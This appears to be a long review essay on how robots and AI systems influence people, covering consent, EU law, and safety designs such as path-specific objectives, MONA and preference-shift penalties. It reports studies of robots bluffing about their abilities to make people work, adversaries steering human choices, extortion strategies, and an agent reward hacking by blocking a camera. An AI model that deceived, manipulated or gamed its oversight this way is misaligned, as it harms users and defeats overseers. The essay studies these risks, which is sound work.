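Attachment also makes it harder to withdraw consent. Berzuk and colleagues recount that in 2023 the companion chatbot Replika lost its ability to hold erotic conversations. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention and later restored the feature for people whose "relationship" had begun before the change. Those users could have deleted the app at any time, but once they were attached, leaving would have been far more painful than on the first day.

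The same difficulty arises with robots that are meant to help. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study of a small humanoid robot, NAO, with an autistic child. In a session of about 15 minutes, the child showed fewer of the behaviours the researchers associated with autism than in the classroom, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The researchers warned of permanent attachment and of a preference for robots over people. A single session with one child is weak evidence of benefit. Berzuk and colleagues think the benefit may require many more sessions, which would increase the risk of attachment. A parent can consent on the child's behalf, but often only to a standard contract that the company won't negotiate.

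Periodically asking people to renew their agreement helps more if the robot also tells them how their behaviour has changed. After six months, the robot could tell its owner that they now accept its suggestions twice as often as in the first week, or that they see friends less. This information did not exist when the owner first agreed.

### People who never agreed to anything

A car's owner can at least accept its terms of use, but the commuter in the next lane has no contract with the company and may not know which company it is. By driving, the commuter arguably accepts the ordinary risks of traffic, including the occasional pushy merge, but it is much less plausible that they accept a series of merges meant to change how they drive. Their only practical way to refuse is to take another road.

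A notice on the car would not solve this, because a driver has only a second or two to read it and reading it does not amount to consent. For other road users, openness therefore has to mean something less than consent. A company could publish what its planner rewards and whether the cars remember individual drivers, so that journalists and regulators could examine the details on the commuter's behalf. People could then discover the influence, though most commuters would never look it up.

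### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has made part of this view law. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

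Both prohibitions apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others. The ban on manipulative techniques also requires that the system appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

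The Act's preamble answers some of the questions that philosophers raise. It covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the influence need not be hidden. Under the preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, and the harm may build up over time. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

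Gradual influence by a robot could therefore fall under the ban. Suppose a companion robot learns that looking sad gets its confused elderly owner to buy upgrades, and over a year the owner spends most of their savings. The robot would be exploiting a vulnerability due to age or disability, and the total loss would be significant even if no single purchase was. A robot that used the same sad look to get its owner to take a daily walk would probably be lawful. The ban is therefore much narrower than the view that good results never excuse manipulation.

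The merging car would be a weak case. It changes the commuter's decisions, and one could argue that hiding its purpose impairs their ability to make informed decisions. But losing a few seconds a day is hardly significant harm. A crash would qualify, and severe anxiety about driving might, if someone could show that the merges were likely to cause either. Another, more technical obstacle is that the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies only a few of its articles to high-risk AI in motor vehicles, which have their own safety legislation, and Article 5 is not one of them.

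Berzuk and colleagues explain that Canadian tort law, which governs the care people owe each other even without a contract, protects those who have not consented to the consequences of someone else's conduct. It also imposes special duties on businesses that profit from a risk. For example, a bar must take steps to keep its customers safe because it makes money from drink that lowers their inhibitions. Berzuk and colleagues argue that companies should meet a similar standard if their robots use social behaviour to lower people's guard.

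A duty of care could protect a commuter by requiring the company to take reasonable care to avoid harming other drivers. Nobody would have to decide whether the car had manipulated the commuter. But such a claim normally requires an injury that can be traced to the company's conduct, which is difficult when the cause is a habit that formed over months. Carroll and colleagues report a similar problem with personalised advertising in the United States. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent, though courts still treat it as key evidence, and it is hard to prove what would have misled a reasonable person when every customer sees something different. A car that adapts to each driver would raise the same difficulty.

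### Open influence can still be manipulative

Many familiar forms of manipulation are open. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In an example from Moti Gorin, an employee wants to be promoted instead of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, so he drinks in front of her and praises drunkenness. He makes no secret of his aim, but knowing it doesn't protect her.

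Carroll and colleagues suggest a way to defend the requirement of covertness. If someone knows about the influence, it is persuasion when they meaningfully assent to it and coercion when they don't. This handles some cases but fits Gorin's badly. His colleague doesn't assent to being tempted, so the influence would count as coercion, even though she can still choose not to drink.

Robots could easily use this kind of influence. A companion robot could tell its owner every evening that it will be lonely if they go out, and the owner could know that it is a machine trying to keep them at home. HRI Value Compass describes a study of a companion robot for people drinking alone, who were more likely to follow its suggestions when it was engaging than when it acted as a moderator. They presumably knew in both cases that a robot was advising them, but its manner still affected how likely they were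 to comply.

So openness is not enough. A defender of this view should also consider whether the influence gives people a reason they can judge, and Klenk's account improves on the idea of hidden influence by including this test. For example, a robot that says "you haven't seen your sister for a month" gives its owner a reason to call her, but one that sighs until they pick up the phone only makes it unpleasant not to call.

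### Social life is full of unannounced influence

The opposite objection is that the view condemns too much. People dress up for job interviews, flatter their hosts and hide their irritation, usually without explaining why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation and deception are common and often benign or even valuable, especially in courtship. Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, because it smooths over awkwardness and puts insecure people at ease. If a friend may influence people in these ways without announcing it, it seems unfair to forbid a robot to do the same.

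Buss also doubts that manipulation takes away autonomy, since the person still makes their own choice. *Autonomy and online manipulation* similarly argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. These arguments weaken the claim that the timid commuter has lost control of their life. The commuter still decides when to brake, and a researcher would have to show that the merges had made them less able to act on their own judgement. But the complaint that the car treats them as a mechanism doesn't depend on a loss of autonomy.

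One reply to the objection is that robots differ from friends. Berzuk and colleagues note that people expect those who influence them to be open to influence in return, whereas a robot only appears to be influenced. This is true of a companion robot that pretends to be hurt, but less true of the merging car, which a stubborn commuter may be able to train to wait.

A better reply is that people already know about most everyday influence in general terms. Nobody announces that they have dressed up for an interview, but employers know that candidates do, and can allow for it. The openness requirement can therefore apply to the general practice rather than to each act. A robot need not explain each smile if its owner knows that it smiles to encourage them and can tell it to stop. Drivers know that other drivers are sometimes pushy, and allow for it. But they don't yet know that an autonomous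 car might push in to change how they drive in future, so a company that wanted to rely on this defence would first have to tell them.

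## The view that robots should have no incentive to change people

A robot that is open about its influence can still have an incentive to change people. Some AI safety researchers want to remove that incentive. They would allow a robot to affect people, since it can hardly avoid doing so, but they think its objective should not reward it for changing them. The merging car may make the commuter brake this morning, but it should not get a higher score for having made the commuter timid by next month.

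Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system can have no incentive to change someone's preferences without having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system with neither incentive, because people also change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

### An optimiser finds its own methods

Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that scores well when it correctly predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, although its designers wanted only the better predictions.

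Designers could penalise unwanted methods, but only those they anticipate. If they penalised the merging car for forcing its way in, it might learn that creeping over the line every morning for a month works just as well.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Farquhar and colleagues would rather build a system with no incentive to influence such beliefs than one with an incentive to encourage the right ones. A commuter's driving habits seem delicate too, since few engineers could say exactly how assertive a commuter should be.

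This argument is strongest for systems that learn their own strategies. Engineers have a fair chance of foreseeing what a car will do if it only chooses among a hundred simple manoeuvres, using a driver model they wrote by hand.

### Power over people, even when nobody abuses it

A political argument for the view applies even to a robot that never misbehaves. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination.

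The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the idea to superintelligent machines. He argues that even if engineers made the machines friendly, people would depend on their goodwill as pets depend on their owners, and he regards such dependence as slavery. Luck (2025) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad.

One merging car has nothing like this power, but a company that runs thousands of them might have a little. A single software update could change what every commuter in a city learns to expect, without giving them any say in the change.

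This argument supports limits on the company more directly than it supports any particular design. A company that removes the car's incentive to train commuters can restore it in the next update. In Pettit's theory, power stops being domination when the people subject to it can control how it is used. So a design would protect commuters' freedom better if a regulator enforced it on the public's behalf than if the company adopted it voluntarily.

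### Leaving the changed person out of the calculation

The merging car benefits from making the commuter timid. Engineers can't stop merges from having this effect, but they can have the car ignore it when scoring its options. Farquhar and colleagues call such a scoring rule a path-specific objective.

Let U be the total reward the robot expects, a the action it is considering, and D(a) the way the delicate part of the world would develop after that action. An ordinary planner chooses

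the a that maximises U(a, D(a))

A planner with a path-specific objective chooses

the a that maximises U(a, D(ā))

where ā is a default action, such as waiting. D(ā) stays the same whatever the robot does, so no action can earn points by changing the delicate part.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific planner scores every option as though the person will stay where they are, so pushing them gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot notices and takes the short path, and its objective gives it no reason to pull them out.

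In the merging game, suppose that the commuter always keeps going, but that one failed merge would make them yield from then on. With a δ of 0.95, the car can expect 19 more mornings on average. An ordinary planner calculates:

- merge today: −5 + 19 × 3 = 52
- wait every day: 1 + 19 × 1 = 20

The car merges unless engineers treat the commuter's habit as delicate. If they do, the later mornings add the same amount to both options, whichever default the engineers choose. The car then compares only today's scores, −5 for merging and 1 for waiting, so it waits and gives up 32 points. If the commuter already yields, the car merges and earns 3 points a morning.

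The car may still signal, edge forward or make a driver brake if engineers count only lasting habits as delicate, meaning that the car should have no incentive to change them. If they counted immediate reactions too, the car would plan as though drivers ignored it, like older cars that treated people as obstacles.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a difficult ethical choice. Engineers also need a good simulation, because experiments alone cannot measure these path-specific effects over more than one step.

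### Charging the robot for changes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a penalty instead. Their recommender maximises

r(current) + ν₁ × r(initial) + ν₂ × r(random)

Each r measures how engaging the chosen items are under a different set of preferences: those the user has now, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the system had recommended items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third terms count. A system that changes its users' preferences a lot will do well on the first term but usually badly on the other two.

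In a simulation with equal weights, a system trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by those they would have developed with random recommendations. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30%, but the recommendations were much closer to what users would otherwise have wanted. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users would increase engagement, so the result shows that a penalty can work, but not how much engagement would be lost with real people.

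Suppose the merging car loses c points on every morning when the commuter yields because of its earlier merges. The car still loses 6 points on the first day by training the commuter, but now gains only 2 − c on each later day. With 19 later mornings, training is still worthwhile if c is below about 1.7, so a penalty of 1 point would not stop the car.

A penalty can also be too large. Suppose the commuter has become a gentler driver since having a child, and the penalty applies to any departure from their original habit. If c is above 2, the car gets less from a commuter who yields (3 − c) than from one who keeps going (1). The penalty would then give the car a new incentive to make the commuter assertive again. Carroll and colleagues likewise don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences fixed.

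### Planning only for today

A simpler proposal is to give the robot a short planning horizon. If the car counts only this morning's points, it has no reason to try to change the commuter's future behaviour. In the merging game it acts exactly like the path-specific car, but it also ignores every other long-term consequence, such as wear on its brakes.

Krueger and colleagues found that the way engineers train such a system can bring the incentive back. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but lowered the next reward by a full point. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore defect, and simple short-sighted learners did.

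The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each still learned only from immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate scored better later, so the training process copied them. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it.

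A robotaxi company could make the same mistake. Suppose its cars plan for one morning at a time, but every month the company copies the highest-scoring version of the software to the whole fleet. Over 20 mornings, a version that happens to merge earns 52 points and one that waits earns 20, as in the calculation above. The company would spread the version that trains commuters, even though nobody had asked for software that does this.

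Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from one learner's actions went to another learner. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon but let an overseer supply the foresight. The agent maximises

r = r_I + r_A

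where r_I is its immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the future. They prove that this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it may still have one to mislead the overseer.

With this design, the merging car could refuse to yield to a commuter who kept taking its turn. It would lose 6 points that morning by merging, so it would merge only if an engineer gave merging at least 6 points more approval than waiting. The car would still change the commuter's behaviour, but through a plan that a person had considered and approved.

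The approval must not depend on the actual outcomes of the agent's actions. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes, the agent again learned unwanted multi-step strategies. A company would risk the same result if it gave more approval to manoeuvres that had made commuters yield.

The agent also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to experts, who would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

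*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that agents trained this way can perform poorly when the approval is imperfect. In a small grid world, an agent could cheat by blocking a camera. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With ideal approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With approval from a model trained to imitate an overseer, the best agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents only briefly, so longer training might improve the result.

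### Compared with whom?

To penalise a robot for changing someone, engineers need a baseline for how that person would otherwise have behaved. The merging game has no obvious baseline, because if the car didn't exist, the commuter would have no habit of yielding to it or blocking it. Engineers have to imagine a different car in its place, and their choice of car determines what the penalty does.

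| Baseline | What the commuter would do | When the real car pays |
|---|---|---|
| A car that always waits | Keep going | When the commuter yields |
| A car that always merges | Yield | When the commuter keeps going |
| A car that merges half the time, at random | Yield, which averages 0.5 points instead of −1 | When the commuter keeps going |
| The commuter's habit on the first morning | Whatever they did then | When the commuter changes for any reason |

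Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. A similar baseline fails here because a car that merged at random would itself teach commuters to yield, so the real car could make the commuter timid without being penalised. Using the first morning as the baseline has a different problem. Carroll and colleagues observe in their work on manipulation that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good, such as when a news service keeps someone informed.

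Experiments may not supply a baseline either. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) considers people who stopped giving a chatbot difficult writing tasks after learning that it does them badly. A trial of a better chatbot may then miss the improvement, because nobody gives it those tasks. Similarly, commuters who have spent a year around one version of a car bring their habits from that year to a trial of the next version.

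Defenders of path-specific objectives can rightly reply that removing the incentive requires only a baseline that the car's actions cannot affect, not knowledge of how an uninfluenced commuter would behave. In the merging game, every such baseline gives the same result.

But the result depends on the habits people already have. A commuter who doesn't yield on the first morning can keep going first, while one who yields has to keep yielding. The car has no incentive to strengthen the second commuter's habit, but it benefits from that habit every day. Engineers could instead use traffic law as the baseline and penalise the car for teaching people to yield more or less than the law requires. This would be fairer, but it would be a moral standard someone had chosen, and there is often no equivalent law for a companion robot.

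Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. They accept that "doing nothing" can be hard to specify, and conclude that designers should be especially cautious where it is. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give up on neutrality because they consider it implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing people's preferences. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but limit how far it may shift that person's preferences. Unlike a penalty, such a limit holds however much the system would gain by exceeding it. Within the limit, the system may still gain by changing people, which the strict view forbids.

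### Effects that nobody intends

A robot with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where it reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

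Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut when used as a mallet.

Driving habits may be less stable than that. The commuter in the earlier example starts refusing to let the car in after its fourth merge in six mornings. A car with no incentive to change the commuter's habits would still make that fourth merge, because it looks worthwhile that day, whereas the long-range planner did not. Short-sighted recommenders that choose clickbait have the same fault, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

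A robot with no incentive to change people can still change them in ways that have serious effects. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose some of their flying skills. Passengers could suffer if such a pilot had to take over.

Defenders can reply that accidental influence is usually less dangerous than influence that benefits the robot. A planner that benefits from timid commuters will look for the drivers who give in most easily and improve its methods as it learns about them. It has no incentive to do this when its influence is only a side effect. The recommender simulation partly supports this reply, since removing the incentive reduced the drift, but it cannot show how large the difference would be on a road.

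Supporters of this view can also make engineers responsible for the side effects. The engineers could monitor how commuters change and set limits for the car, which would still gain nothing from those changes. In the example, a limit of three merges in any six mornings would keep the commuter careful. But to choose that limit, the engineers would need to know how a fourth merge would affect the commuter, so they would have to study how people adapt as closely as the designers of a long-range planner do.

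## Can people protect themselves by learning?

How strict such limits need to be depends partly on how well people can protect themselves. If commuters soon learn to handle a car that keeps pushing in, its influence will fade on its own. If learning doesn't help them, or even makes them easier to steer, someone else has to protect them.

### Drivers who stopped yielding

The most direct evidence that people learn to resist comes from a driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, with 45 participants online and ten in a laboratory. Each participant met an autonomous car 36 times in a simulator, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car used nested optimisation and the reward that favours a slower human driver. Participants earned points for getting further along the road, staying on it and not crashing, and could see their score throughout.

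The online participants watched an animation of how each meeting began, then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Across the three settings, they passed significantly more often at the last meeting than at the first (Z = −5.798, p < .001). Z measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce, and anything beyond about 2 in either direction is significant. In the longer version of the study by Sagheb and colleagues, Z is −4.583 for the highway and −3.838 for the intersection. The change at the roundabout was not significant (Z = −1.155, p = .248). People had rarely yielded there even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose.

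The laboratory participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. By their last meeting with the car, they got significantly further along the road in all three settings, including the roundabout. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the online participants learned to ignore the car, while those in the laboratory learned to anticipate and avoid it.

Participants in the laboratory had practised alone until they drove expertly, so they probably didn't improve just by getting used to the controls. But they had not practised near another car, and no comparison group drove beside a car that wasn't trying to slow them down. Some of the change may have come from people growing bolder in a simulator, where they only lost points for crashing. The car also never adjusted to what people had learned, which made it an easy opponent. In a later experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone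 that planned in the same way. They seemed to insist on going first more often towards the end of 25 crossings, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .09).

The study is good evidence that people can learn to resist a predictable machine when they can see the results of resisting. People on the one-lane bridge also soon discovered that a cautious car would back off. But a robot can also act in ways that prevent such discoveries.

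### One plate instead of two

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, imagine a person and a robot setting a table. There are two turns, and on each turn either of them can bring up to two plates, but they cannot both carry at once. Both want plates on the table, and each would rather the other did the work. Each player's score is

score = plates on the table − c × (plates carried on turn 1)² − c × (plates carried on turn 2)²

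where c is that player's cost of effort. It is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both numbers, but the person knows only their own.

Bringing one plate is worth 1 − c to the player who carries it, and bringing two is worth 2 − 4c. A robot that isn't trying to influence anyone therefore brings two plates if its c is below 1/3, one if c is between 1/3 and 1, and none if c is higher. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does all the carrying if two plates are worth the effort to both players. With a c of 0.2, this robot should bring two plates each turn.

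Suppose the robot brings only one plate. A person who takes this at face value concludes that the robot can't manage a second plate, and on the next turn they fetch two plates themselves.

| | Robot carries | Person carries | Plates on the table | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot shows what it can do | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot holds back | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

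The robot gains 0.4 points by holding back, the person loses 2, and the table is a plate short.

This works on a trusting person, someone who assumes that the robot doesn't choose its actions to affect their beliefs. A fully rational person knows that the robot might be bluffing. They can work out that a successful bluff benefits any robot with c above 1/7, because 3 − c is then more than 4 − 8c. From a single plate, they can therefore infer only that c is between 1/7 and 1, and what they do next depends on what they already believed about robots.

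Losey and Sadigh compare two such prior beliefs. One is a uniform prior, in which the person considers every c from 0 to 1.5 equally likely. After seeing one plate, the rational person's average estimate of c is 4/7, and the trusting person's is 2/3. Both estimates are above 1/3, so both people fetch the plates. The rational person knows the robot could be bluffing, but fetching the plates is still reasonable because only 2 in 9 of the robots that would bring one plate are bluffing. This robot is one of them, so the rational person is fooled too.

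The other prior is a Boltzmann distribution, under which low costs are much more likely than high ones. If every robot that stood to gain from bluffing did so, about 85% of the robots bringing one plate would be bluffing. After seeing the robot bring one plate, the rational person has an estimate of only 0.22, which is too low for them to help, so the robot does best to carry all four. The trusting person's estimate rises to 0.43, and they fetch two plates as before. So careful reasoning protects people here only if they already have a good idea of what the robot can do.

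More dinners with the same robot would not necessarily correct the mistake, because a robot that never brings a second plate never reveals that it could. To find out, the person would have to refuse to help. Suppose that a refusal leaves one plate on the table that evening, so the person loses 1 point, and that a bluffing robot then does all the carrying every later evening, so the person gains 2 points each time. With a 2 in 9 chance that the robot is bluffing, the test is worthwhile for anyone with a δ above about 0.69. A trusting person would never try it, because they don't suspect that the robot is bluffing.

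Misleading a person can also help both sides, or backfire on the robot. In another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a robot and a simulated person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over, and both did better than when the robot used either of the two other planning methods. But when the person learned nothing from the robot's movements, the misleading robot sometimes did worse than robots using the other methods.

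### Confident and mistaken

Losey and Sadigh then tested a similar trick on ten volunteers. Each used a keyboard to move an on-screen cart and balance a pendulum on it, with help from a virtual robot. The robot helped throughout in five trials, but in the other five it unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person more involved.

With the second robot, which unbalanced the pendulum, people worked significantly more of the time and the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. People felt they understood both robots about equally well, with average ratings of 5.05 for the unbalancing robot and 5.45 for the helpful one on a seven-point scale. Both robots had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but when people rated whether each robot was trying to do this, they gave the unbalancing robot 3.45 and the helpful one 5.60.

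This suggests that people can misread a robot without noticing, although ten people and five trials are weak evidence. The 3.45 also overstates the mistake, because it combines agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright with disagreement that "the robot had a different objective than I did". The robot did have a different objective, since its designers also rewarded it for making people work. Participants who suspected this were partly right. They reported adapting more to this robot, which is what its designers wanted them to do.

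### Machines that study how people choose

A machine can also learn which feedback will steer people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict people's choices from records of earlier players. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and used it on new volunteers.

In the simplest task, people chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to get people to pick one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 volunteers picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected when both squares have equal rewards.

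The adversary managed this by controlling which feedback people learned from, though all of it was accurate. It started by rewarding the target often enough to form a habit. Once someone had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the person didn't see them. If the person tried the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often to draw them back. Some people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

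In a second task, 139 volunteers had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw a rarer one. The adversary chose the order of the shapes without seeing any individual's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary could only change the order.

The third experiment was a repeated trust game, which is closer to a relationship. In each of ten rounds, the person received 20 units and could send any part of them to the machine. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the machine chose how much to give back. In records of 232 people playing with a partner that repaid at random, people usually sent more after a generous repayment.

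Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It began with high repayments, which won people's trust, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. With 209 volunteers, it earned significantly more than the random partner. They trained another adversary to make both players' total earnings equal, and with 155 volunteers the gap was significantly smaller than with the random partner. People could see every repayment and stop sending money at any time. But generous early repayments look the same whether a partner is fair or preparing to take advantage, and ten rounds left people little time to recover once the generous repayments stopped.

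These experiments used small stakes and didn't tell people that the machine had an aim. The adversary's power was also limited, since it steered real people to the target only 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for its simulated person. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversarial rewards in the same kinds of choice and key-pressing tasks and found that 36% of people resisted. Those people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. A person's earlier behaviour partly predicted how susceptible they would be (r = −0.60).

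George and colleagues want auditors to fit a small model to each user's records and look for unusual drift in that user's choices. This could catch manipulation that users cannot see themselves. But a company could use the models' predictions to find the people who are easiest to steer.

### When learning means giving in

In some games, though, the more a person learns, the more the machine gains from them. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, but over many rounds both players can do better by cooperating.

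Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that one player can force a fixed, unequal relation between the two average scores. If X is the extortioner, Y the other player and χ the extortion factor,

X's score − 1 = χ × (Y's score − 1)

The 1 is the score for mutual defection. If χ is 3, X's score exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does, whatever strategy Y uses.

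The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. In a version with a χ of 3 that later experiments used, it cooperates 69% of the time after both players cooperated, and 54% of the time after it defected and Y cooperated. If Y defected, it always defects next. One can work out what this means for a person who cooperates at different rates:

| How often the person cooperates | Person's average score | Extortioner's average score |
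|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Someone who experiments and keeps whatever raises their own score will move down this table, and each step raises the extortioner's score more than theirs. By the end, the extortioner scores more than the 3 each player would get if both simply cooperated, and the person scores less. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory or a quickly changing strategy doesn't help the person escape.

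The only reason to refuse extortion is the hope that the extortioner will change. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing may win a better offer from an opponent that adapts, but it is futile against a fixed program, as it is for the commuter to block a car that will never give way.

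People refuse anyway, at least for a while. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds against a program, without being told what their opponent was. Half played against an extortionate program and half against a generous one, which also made cooperation worthwhile but let the person come out ahead.

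The extortioners earned more than their human opponents but less than the generous programs, because people cooperated with extortioners in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all. A person who cooperated ten percentage points less with the stronger extortioner gave up about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half the students said that equality had affected their decisions.

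*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students. Some played 500 rounds instead of 60, and some knew that their opponent was a computer. Students who played 500 rounds and knew this gave in, and their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round, 30% more than the generous program. In the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

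Neither change was enough alone. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing about the computer still cooperated less with the extortioner. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to learn that cooperating earns them more.

Giving in was the sensible choice for each student in either experiment, because the program would never change. But a company that compared versions of its software on the students who played 60 rounds would find that generosity earned more, while a company that used the well-informed students who played 500 would find that extortion earned more. People who refuse to give in can therefore protect others who will interact with the company's next version, but only if enough of them refuse and keep refusing. In *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, Milinski (2021) makes the related point that disciplining an extortioner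 has no later benefit in a one-off game but may have one in a repeated game.

### Guarding against an AI agent

Recent studies with AI agents suggest that people may be less guarded with a machine than with another person. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either the language model GPT-5.2 or another participant. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another round. Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

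Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used when they could chat every round. Against another person, the most common was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. An estimated 40% of people used it. Against the model, nobody seemed to use it, and 40% seemed to cooperate whatever happened, compared with 15% of those who had a human partner. People who threatened to punish a defection followed through only about half the time.

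This was a reasonable way to treat GPT-5.2, which opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. The estimates are also uncertain, because someone who cooperates unconditionally looks just like someone who would retaliate but never has cause to. But unconditional cooperators would be vulnerable if the model started defecting. Mutual cooperation earned each side 30 points a round, while a model that defected against an unconditional cooperator would earn 37 and leave that person with nothing.

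People do notice when an AI system is unreliable, but slowly. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant sometimes gave misleading explanations. Trust declined by a small but significant amount as the tasks went on, and it was lower after longer runs of misleading explanations that people had detected. Runs of correct explanations restored it. Adjusting trust in this way is sensible when an assistant's mistakes are unintentional. It would work badly if the assistant deliberately alternated good and bad advice, because each stretch of good advice would restore people's trust before the next piece of bad advice.

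In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), people adapted more slowly than the best language model when an opponent switched strategy, though they kept up more cooperation afterwards. Only ten people took part, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

### What makes resistance possible

The drivers in the simulator could try passing the car, see at once how it affected their score, and lose only points if it went wrong. The same experiment is much more dangerous for a commuter on a real road. A commuter who yields every morning never finds out whether the car would have stopped, just as the person setting the table never sees the robot carry two plates.

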